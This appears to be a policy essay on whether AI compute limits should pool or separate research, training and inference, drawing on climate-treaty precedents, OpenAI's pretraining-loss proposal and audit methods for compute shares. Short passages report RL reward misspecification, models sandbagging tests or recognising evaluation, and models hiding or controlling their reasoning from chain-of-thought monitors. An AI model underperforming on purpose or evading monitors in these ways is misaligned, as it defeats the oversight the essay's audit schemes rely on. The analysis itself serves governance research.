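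*Aligning long-term climate mitigation with enhanced methane action* (2024) warns that countries could seriously set back long-term efforts to limit warming if they use stronger methane targets to compensate for weaker carbon dioxide cuts. This can happen when a country adds a methane target to an existing pooled target. Suppose a country has promised to cut its emissions by 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and plans to do so entirely by cutting carbon dioxide. If it then promises to cut methane by 5 million tonnes, measured the same way, and counts this towards the original 20 million, it needs to cut carbon dioxide by only 15 million. The methane target helps in the long run only if the country still makes the full carbon dioxide cut it had planned.

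### Barrett's case for separate agreements

Even an accurate weighted total is of little use if countries ignore it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Barrett (2008) argued that the Kyoto Protocol had put low costs ahead of enforcement. When one agreement covers every gas and industry, its enforcement may depend on the part that is hardest to enforce. He preferred separate but linked agreements, each with its own way of making countries comply.

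Aluminium was one of Barrett's best examples. Twelve countries made 82% of the world's supply and the industry used only two smelting technologies, so governments could set a common standard and restrict trade with countries that refused it. Deforestation caused around 18% of greenhouse gas emissions but was much harder to control, partly because forests can burn down and logging can move elsewhere. Barrett wanted a separate agreement on forests so that weak rules there wouldn't weaken the rules for other sources.

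He also suggested that a separate agreement modelled on the ozone treaty could have controlled Kyoto's three industrial gases more effectively. Governments followed this approach for one of the three, HFCs, by adding them to the ozone treaty itself in 2016.

HFC-23 shows how a common price can go wrong. Kyoto let rich countries meet their limits partly by paying for cuts in poorer ones. Factories that released HFC-23 as a by-product of making refrigerant could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying it as from selling the refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that direct payments could have ended these emissions for less than €100 million, saving €4.6 billion in credits. The high price also gave factories a reason to make more refrigerant so they would have more HFC-23 to destroy.

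Separate agreements can also let countries make progress where they already agree. *The role of non-CO2 greenhouse gases in climate policy* (2006), from the same MIT programme as Reilly's study, recommends an agreement on the gases that are cheaper to cut, so that stalled negotiations over carbon dioxide don't delay those cuts. These gases could still share a limit, which would let countries exchange cuts in one for cuts in another.

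Barrett contrasts the ozone treaty, which members adjusted or amended seven times in its first eleven years, with Kyoto, which after eleven years was only starting its main period of limits. But the separate groups were not the only reason for the difference. The ozone treaty also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it and paid for poorer members to comply. Substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the harmful chemicals were in the best position to sell the replacements, as Barrett acknowledges. His argument shows why a limit on one large basket can be hard to enforce, but not how much of the ozone treaty's success came from dividing the chemicals into groups.

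### Testing a total for computing

Anyone who wants to pool AI computing can ask whether two realistic ways of using the same total would do the same harm. The harm from electricity use would be roughly the same, because a company with 100 units of computing uses about as much power for research as for serving customers if it runs the same chips equally hard. The risk of suddenly more capable models would probably differ, since 90 units of research and 10 of customer service would produce new abilities faster than the reverse.

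Past data could hide this difference. If research and customer service have both grown as companies bought more chips, total computing will seem to predict research quite well. A binding limit would give companies a new reason to cut one to make room for the other, so total computing could stop predicting research just when governments began to rely on it. This resembles the difference between Miller's two sets of scenarios, except that here the limit itself could cause the change.

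Harm also depends on when the computing is used. Suppose a company may use 200 units of computing over two years and needs to spend 100 of them on research to build a much more capable model. If it divides each year's computing equally between research and customers, it finishes the model at the end of the second year. If it puts all of the first year's computing into research, it finishes a year earlier and can spend the second year serving customers. The two-year total is the same, but safety researchers have one year less to prepare. Annual limits on research computing would prevent this, but an annual limit on total computing would not, because the company uses 100 units each year either way.

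Research also resembles a long-lived gas in that its effects last. An answer to a customer's question usually matters only briefly, but a company can use a new training method for years and can't take back a model whose parameters it has published. The comparison is loose, because scientists can measure how fast a gas breaks down, while how long a training method stays useful depends on what people invent next.

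The test can also guide the design of separate limits, since each basket still contains several activities. The CFCs in the ozone treaty's first group were fairly interchangeable in terms of harm. An AI research basket could pass the test if experiments and training runs carried similar risks, but fail it if a few large runs carried most of the danger.

AI negotiators would have a harder time borrowing the ozone treaty's system of weights. An ODP rests on atmospheric physics, so scientists who disagree about its value are still estimating the same quantity. No weight for computing has a comparable basis. The danger from a trillion operations depends on the algorithm, the data, the model and what people do with the result, and it can change when someone finds a better method. Negotiators also haven't agreed on what harm to measure. The dispute over methane suggests that good physics doesn't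 settle the choice of weight when people care about different time periods, so a weight for computing would be still more open to bargaining.

Suppose that a unit of computing used for research is ten times as dangerous as a unit used for customer service, but an agreement counts them equally. A company that divides 100 units evenly creates 50 × 10 + 50 = 550 units of danger. If it moves everything to research, it creates 1,000, and if it moves everything to customer service, it creates only 100. Separate limits of 50 and 50 would keep the danger at or below 550, even if the negotiators never learned the ratio. This arithmetic assumes that the dangers add up, which may not be true of training and inference.

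## Can training and inference computing replace each other?

The choice of baskets also depends on how easily companies can replace one kind of computing with another. If a company can make up for less training with more inference, a limit on training alone will lead it to shift to inference, and its systems will keep improving. A pooled limit avoids that problem, but it needs weights that reflect how much inference computing it takes to replace a unit of training computing. If that amount changes and the weights stay the same, companies can build more capable systems without exceeding the total.

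### More computing for each answer

A company can get better answers from a model without training it further. It can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt the same problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 100. A better-trained model that succeeds on 20% of attempts reaches 87% within nine. A company with the weaker model can therefore reach the same success rate by making about 11 times as many attempts.

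This works only if the company can recognise a correct attempt, which is easy for code that a computer can test and much harder for a business plan. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail on every attempt.

Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that several techniques could cut training computing roughly tenfold, usually by using ten to a hundred times as much computing for each answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on real software bugs. A DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% when any one of 250 attempts could succeed. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) compared a small model given extra inference computing with a model about 14 times larger, using the same total computing for both. The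 small model could do better on mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time, but extra pretraining was more useful for the hardest problems.

Developers' charts can make inference look like a better substitute for training than it is, because they often use a horizontal axis on which each step multiplies the computing by ten. On such an axis, even brute-force repetition produces a steady rise, like the one above from 2% to 18% to 87%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* concludes that OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, is hard to distinguish from what brute force would produce. The essay's guess is that o1 does better than brute force, but it finds little in the published data to show by how much.

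The savings also depend on how many answers a company needs. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ FLOP to answer a question. A second model takes a tenth as much computing to train but 30 times as much to give an equally good answer. The second model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but uses an extra 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each answer, which cancels the saving after about 310 million answers. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, Bornstein and Bedi's estimate for OpenAI, that would take about three hours.

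Inference is therefore a poor substitute for training in a mass-market product, but it could be a good one for a few very valuable tasks, such as finding a better training method. If a government limited only training, companies would have a reason to use much more inference on their own research, where it would be hardest for outsiders to see.

### Why fixed weights can fail

An invented example shows what can go wrong with a pooled limit. Suppose a system's capability is the square root of its training computing, T, times the inference computing it uses on a task, I:

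capability = √(T × I)

Under a pooled limit of 100 units, a company's training and inference count equally. If the company uses 90 units for training and 10 for inference, its capability is √(90 × 10) = 30. If it uses 50 for each, its capability is √(50 × 50) = 50. An inspector would record a total of 100 units in both cases, although capability is two thirds higher in the second.

No fixed pair of weights for training and inference is right for every mix of the two. When the company uses 90 units for training and 10 for inference, a small increase in inference is worth nine times as much as the same increase in training. At 50 and 50, the two increases are worth the same, so equal weights are right only for that mix. At 10 and 90, the increase in training is worth nine times as much.

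The pooled limit still keeps capability at or below 50, however the company divides its 100 units. Negotiators who knew the formula could therefore choose a total that kept capability acceptable even with the best mix. Separate limits of 90 and 10 would hold capability to 30. But a limit of 50 on training alone would set no maximum, because the company could keep adding inference. With 200 units of inference, it would reach a capability of 100.

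New methods could also change the formula. If capability became T^0.3 × I^0.7, a unit of inference would be worth about 2.3 units of training at the same 50–50 mix. The ozone negotiators had a milder version of this problem with halons. A halon's ODP depended on the level of chlorine in the stratosphere, which changes over years, while an AI company can adopt a new training method in months.

The formula applies only to inference that a company concentrates on one problem. Fifty units of computing spread over a million unrelated emails don't make any of them better. A pooled limit on all inference would therefore cover a lot of computing that doesn't replace any training.

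### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

AI rules have often relied on measures of pretraining. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed that AI would advance through more pretraining, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist revived the idea of a limit based on pretraining, but one that would apply to the result rather than the amount of computing.

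Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions reduce the loss. Perplexity expresses the same thing differently, and its logarithm equals the loss. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

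OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the AI evaluation group METR, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press article. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.7 about two and a half months later.

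*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's central passage. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

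A limit on loss has one advantage over a limit on FLOP: it accounts for better algorithms, which lower loss without more computing. But unless the "other measurements" covered later training and inference, Pachocki's limit would work like a separate limit on pretraining and leave everything else unlimited.

That could miss much of OpenAI's recent progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement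 learning.

That pattern changed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores, 机器之心 reports. Some of the difference could come from the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz notes that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have affected the older figures. Even so, nobody yet has a reliable rate for converting loss into capability.

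### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and arguing against using loss alone as a limit. He compared models with similar loss but different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
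| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different scales, so their figures are comparable only within each company. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

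This is strong evidence that developers can improve models a great deal without reducing pretraining loss. It is weaker evidence of how much of one kind of computing can replace another, because o1 and o3 had extra training and also reasoned for longer when they answered. Epoch AI estimates that o1-high's extra training took less than 10% as much computing as GPT-4o's pretraining, which suggests that a little extra training could replace much more pretraining at the time. The advantage may have shrunk as developers used up the easiest gains.

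Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their models' loss look worse. They could change how they adjust the model towards the end of pretraining, or train it on a different objective, without harming the finished product much. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To get a low capability score, the company would have to sell a worse product or train the model to underperform on tests, and auditors would have a better chance of catching deliberate underperformance.

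He worries most that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count towards the limit. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers intended. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a scoring mistake in even one task can reinforce bad behaviour. The company has linked some recent incidents to faulty tasks.

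Kaplan supports this with an automated test of four Claude models that went through post-training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Results from four models made by one company also can't show what would happen if a developer kept pretraining fixed and greatly increased reinforcement learning.

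Stronger pretraining also has risks. OpenAI found that, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning better than earlier models. Kaplan expects monitoring models to improve too, and thinks that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be riskier. He would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

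### Would an incomplete limit still help?

In the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They agree that post-training could continue, and think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then help build more capable systems despite the limit.

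They also describe an easy way to cheat. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this crude trick but might miss subtler versions. To catch those, they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps fine-tune the model to reveal hidden ability.

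Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one company divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would put Anthropic closer to the limit. People at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this wouldn't be hard. In the example, dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same score.

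A more serious problem is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while they waited. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. A company that later broke the limit, or received permission to exceed it, could use several discoveries at once and quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the discoveries before then. The group's own plan to limit research computing has a similar weakness, since companies could switch their chips back to research when the limit ended.

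Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway because it would gain some time, and because governments or companies could add rules about post-training once they had a standard to build on. But Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks restricting the models companies create is a poor way to slow AI when research continues, and would rather cap computing. Both arguments are reasonable, but the case for starting with pretraining is stronger if later rules follow quickly, before developers have had time to move most of their effort into post-training.

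Negotiators could avoid much of this displacement by counting pretraining and post-training together, as the EU does, or by giving post-training its own limit, as MIRI's draft does. A pooled training limit would still have the problem of weights.

### Research in place of larger training runs

Companies can also replace computing with better methods. Kaplan says most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run, even with no restriction on how fast it did research.

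*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Still, Aguirre and Miotti's proposed ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP would not have affected the models Kaplan describes. Laws in California and New York also use 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵.

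The disclosure also creates a problem for AI 2040: Plan A, which relies on monitoring every group of chips large enough to make dangerous use of published algorithms. backslashN worries that small, unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough for such use, if they aren't already. A per-run threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved, eventually becoming too low for inspectors to enforce.

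Limiting research itself might slow this process. To judge how much, a government would need to know how far research depends on computing. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

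*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing didn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. For example, if progress had doubled from 1 unit a month to 2, AI's help would account for 0.8 of the extra unit.

The estimate is quite uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the tests give an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tests also mostly use tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

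Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to produce this change. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on both training computing and algorithms, so if training computing isn't growing faster, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and experiment computing matter equally, progress is the square root of their product, as in the earlier example, so labour must increase about 4 to 9 times (the square of 2 to 3). Cotra puts the current figure at around 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

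### How much research a compute cap would stop

Cotra's calculation leaves experiment computing unchanged, but a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. If the company leaves research computing unchanged, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If it also quadruples research computing, progress speeds up by a factor of four. Splitting the credit in proportion to the exponents gives labour 55% and computing 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's help and 36% to extra research computing.

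The two figures partly measure different things. If the company bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI in a sense caused both effects. But a government could still have prevented the second effect by capping research computing, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result supports such a cap.

The 55–45 division assumes that the company can get more computing at a constant price, but it may have to pay more or take chips away from customers. In the same model, AI's share of the combined effect rises to 80% if the cost of an additional unit of computing increases about 2.5-fold with each doubling. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the same figure. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic's research computing grew.

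Many past AI innovations needed little computing to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments in each original paper took and how fast the hardware was. About half the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half.

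The two caps would have stopped different work. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips, so they could have gone ahead under either cap. ZeRO, a method for dividing a training run among many chips, needed a negligible number of operations but hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Like ZeRO, nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model.

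Barnett's method could understate or overstate the effect of a cap. It leaves out the computing needed for failed experiments, much of the later testing on larger models, and everything companies kept secret. But researchers under a cap would also economise by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. The study covers only pretraining. It also counts every innovation equally, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

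Research also increasingly requires more computing. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold each year. If the trend continued, the median innovation of that kind in 2028 would take around 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used would be about as fast as 1,000 H100s. A cap could therefore slow future research more than Barnett's historical results suggest, unless researchers adapted.

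Tadepalli's argument for a cap is compatible with Barnett's finding that strict caps would have left many discoveries possible. In Tadepalli's model, if a government cut experiment computing by 90% and labour stayed the same, research would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its previous pace. Slowing it to 10% would require a cut of more than 99%.

The cap would slow research more if it also covered the AI models that do the research, since their labour is inference on the company's own chips. If AI did all the research labour, a 90% cut to both labour and experiments would reduce the pace of research to 10% of its previous level. If the cap covered only experiments, the company could make up some of the loss by running more AI researchers. A limit on research computing would work much better if it put experiments and internal inference in the same basket.

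## Can inspectors tell which limit a workload falls under?

A limit on research computing works only if inspectors can tell research from other uses. A chemist can tell a CFC from a halon by testing the gas in a cylinder. But the same AI chip can be used to train a model and, an hour later, to answer customers' questions, and examining the chip won't show how it was used.

### What auditors have to check

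In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives auditors two tasks, confirming that a company uses the computing they can see as it claims and confirming that it has no other computing. A pooled limit requires only the second task and a count of the total.

Suppose a company declares 100 units of computing, 15 of them for research. Under a pooled limit of 100, auditors are finished once they have counted 100 units and found no others. Under a separate limit of 15 on research, they also have to establish what all 100 units were used for. If 5 of the other 85 units were really used for research, the company would be doing a third more research than it reported.

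Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, needs both checks. For example, if companies must get approval before large training runs, auditors have to know that no other chips are training a model without approval. A government that combined a pooled limit with a rule like that would still have to sort workloads. It could avoid sorting only if it relied on the pooled limit alone, or on a capacity limit, and let companies decide how much research to do.

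### Larsen and Dean's accounting method

In their November 2026 proposal, Larsen and Dean describe how a company could measure its own computing use so that outsiders can check it. The company first records every job its chips run, with the chip type, the hours used and who started it. Each job is one of four types: research and development (R&D), inference for customers, internal inference, or monitoring. For an R&D job, the company also records the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output is used in training. It also keeps transcripts, except where it has agreed not to retain a customer's data.

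The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. One made-up entry in the proposal lists an R&D job that used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100s to a GB200, that comes to about 243,000 H100-hours.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on what models can do, which makes the category nearly the same as research computing. The company also estimates how much of its computing is idle, including spare chips, chips down for repair and new racks not yet in use. Without that estimate, auditors couldn't tell whether idle chips explained a gap between the chips a company has and the jobs it recorded.

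The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor verifies them. Larsen and Dean give an example of what a company might report, and show how the shares could look after it moved computing away from capabilities research:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output later used for training | 2% | 1% |
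| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean describe the 2% in their blog post as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. They also appear to include the 2% in capabilities work, since their totals for that work are 66% before the change and 20% after.

Each report would include the rates used to convert chips, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The company would choose these projects at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a share s of the computing in that category really belonged under capabilities, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions came from a misclassified project would be about

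1 − (1 − s)³⁰

If a tenth of the computing were in the wrong category, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of it, but that chance would fall to 26% if only a hundredth were. The sample is therefore likely to expose large errors, provided readers can recognise capabilities research from a description.

Companies could still misreport. Executives might lie, staff might mislead executives, or a company might gradually classify more doubtful projects in its own favour without anyone meaning to deceive. Larsen and Dean think the basic method isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. They also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, such as financial reports.

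The 6% error could be a percentage of all the company's computing or of the figure it reports. In the first case, if a company reported exactly 15%, the cap Larsen and Dean propose, the true share could be 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. In the second, the true share would be at most about 15.9%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The larger error could shorten that delay considerably. They published quickly because they considered the problem urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

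### Customer conversations that become training data

If a company answers a customer's question and later trains a model on the answer, Larsen and Dean would count the computing used to produce the answer as capabilities work, even if the company trained on a paraphrase.

This choice determines whether the computing that produces the company's training data counts as capabilities research. In the "after" column of the table, the company uses 52% of its computing to serve customers. If it trained on a tenth of that output and the computing behind it counted as capabilities research, about 5% of the company's computing would move into that category. The company would then have to cut its other capabilities research from 19% to about 15% to keep the total at 20%. If the conversations still counted as customer service, it could train on them without cutting other research, and it would get more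 training data as it gained customers.

A government that wants to limit research should care about what a company gains from training on these conversations, as well as how much computing it uses. The company could reasonably object that training on the answers required little extra computing, because it would have answered the questions anyway. But counting the conversations also gives it a reason to train on only the most useful ones.

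The rule needs to specify when computing counts as well as which category it falls under. If a company trains in September on conversations from March, it could correct its March report or add the March computing to its September total. Adding it to September would be simpler because nobody would have to reopen old reports. But this could push the company over its September limit because of work it did six months earlier, so it would need to know the rule in advance.

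### Inference that generates training data

During reinforcement learning, a model makes practice attempts. Larsen and Dean classify these attempts as internal inference and count them under capabilities, much as Erben and colleagues would count them as training.

There is a strong case for counting the computing used to generate attempts during training, because leaving it out could make a limit on training almost meaningless. Suppose a training process uses 90 units of computing to generate attempts for every 10 it uses to adjust the model's parameters. If a limit of 100 units counted only the adjustments, a company could use 1,000 units in total before reaching it. Such a limit would have left out nearly all the computing used to train AlphaGo Zero.

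This inference is hard to recognise because it looks the same as the computation used to answer a customer, so auditors have to find out where the answer went. The category can also change later. If a company tests a model for dangerous behaviour and keeps the transcripts, the test counts as safety work until someone uses the transcripts to train a more capable model.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

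Suppose researchers teach a model to follow instructions more accurately. The model may become less likely to delete files it was told to leave alone, and also better at writing software. Larsen and Dean would put this project under capabilities because it improves them, even if the researchers cared only about safety.

Read literally, their test would put a lot of safety research under the limit. Post-training can make a model more honest and better at programming at the same time, and it would be hard to separate the computing used for each. But elsewhere in the proposal, Larsen and Dean define other R&D as work with "minimal" effects on capabilities, which is a looser test than no effect. They accept that many edge cases exist, and think the exact line matters little so long as companies can't greatly improve their models with work outside the capabilities category.

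A strict rule makes safety research compete with capabilities research for the same computing. If a company has 15 units for capabilities work and starts a 5-unit project on how models follow instructions, it has only 10 units left for other work under that limit. It might choose safety projects that don't affect capabilities, even when a different project would do more to make its models safe. A looser rule would protect the project but let the company decide which of its research is mainly about safety. The strict rule is the better choice for a government that fears fast progress more than lost safety research, but it is harder to defend if the most useful safety research also improves models.

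Auditors can trace whether a conversation or a practice attempt went into training, but no record lets them fully determine which limit a research project falls under. The project's effect is partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers may not know it until they finish. Under a plan that requires minimum shares for safety research, the same judgement would also decide whether a company had met its minimum.

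### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has already sorted some of its own computing. In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It said it tracks computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

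About 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if the work advanced safety and capability equally.

That choice could greatly change the reported percentage. If 6 of every 100 units of research computing went purely to safety and another 14 served both purposes equally, Anthropic would report 6% under its own rule and 20% under the opposite one. Anthropic hasn't said how large the mixed category is in these figures, so outsiders can't calculate the range.

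IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the figures leave out the computing for safety classifiers, which check how people use the models. Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less computing than training frontier models, so a small share of computing doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. The company calls the measurements prototypes and says comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks.

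The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing, not of all its computing. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes 64% of the company's total computing, and safety and other non-capabilities research takes 4%. That 4% of the total is about 6% of research computing (4 ÷ 68). Two companies could therefore publish 4% and 6% for the same division of work, which is one reason to agree on a common method before setting any limits.

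Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gives a rough picture of its total computing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third, or under $3 billion, on serving customers. These are shares of spending over six months, whereas the safety figures are shares of computing in one week, so combining them would give only a crude estimate. But Anthropic has divided its computing bill by purpose in a document where misleading investors could have legal consequences, which is close to what Larsen and Dean recommend.

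Companies will need AI to do much of the sorting. KSL reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic has tried automated classification for a related purpose, measuring how much of its research AI does. According to IT之家, the company grouped about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. Sorting work by its effect on capabilities would be harder, and outside auditors would want to check a sample themselves rather than rely on the audited company's own model.

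Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's review of research at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the removals and whether a finding depended on the missing information. Anthropic said it made the removals to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A report on computing shares should be easier to publish, since a few percentages reveal little about how a model works. The public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement about borderline projects.

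### Checking a rival country's data centres

Company records are less useful between rival governments. An American inspector in a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese inspector in a Texan one, would have little reason to trust records produced by software the other side controls.

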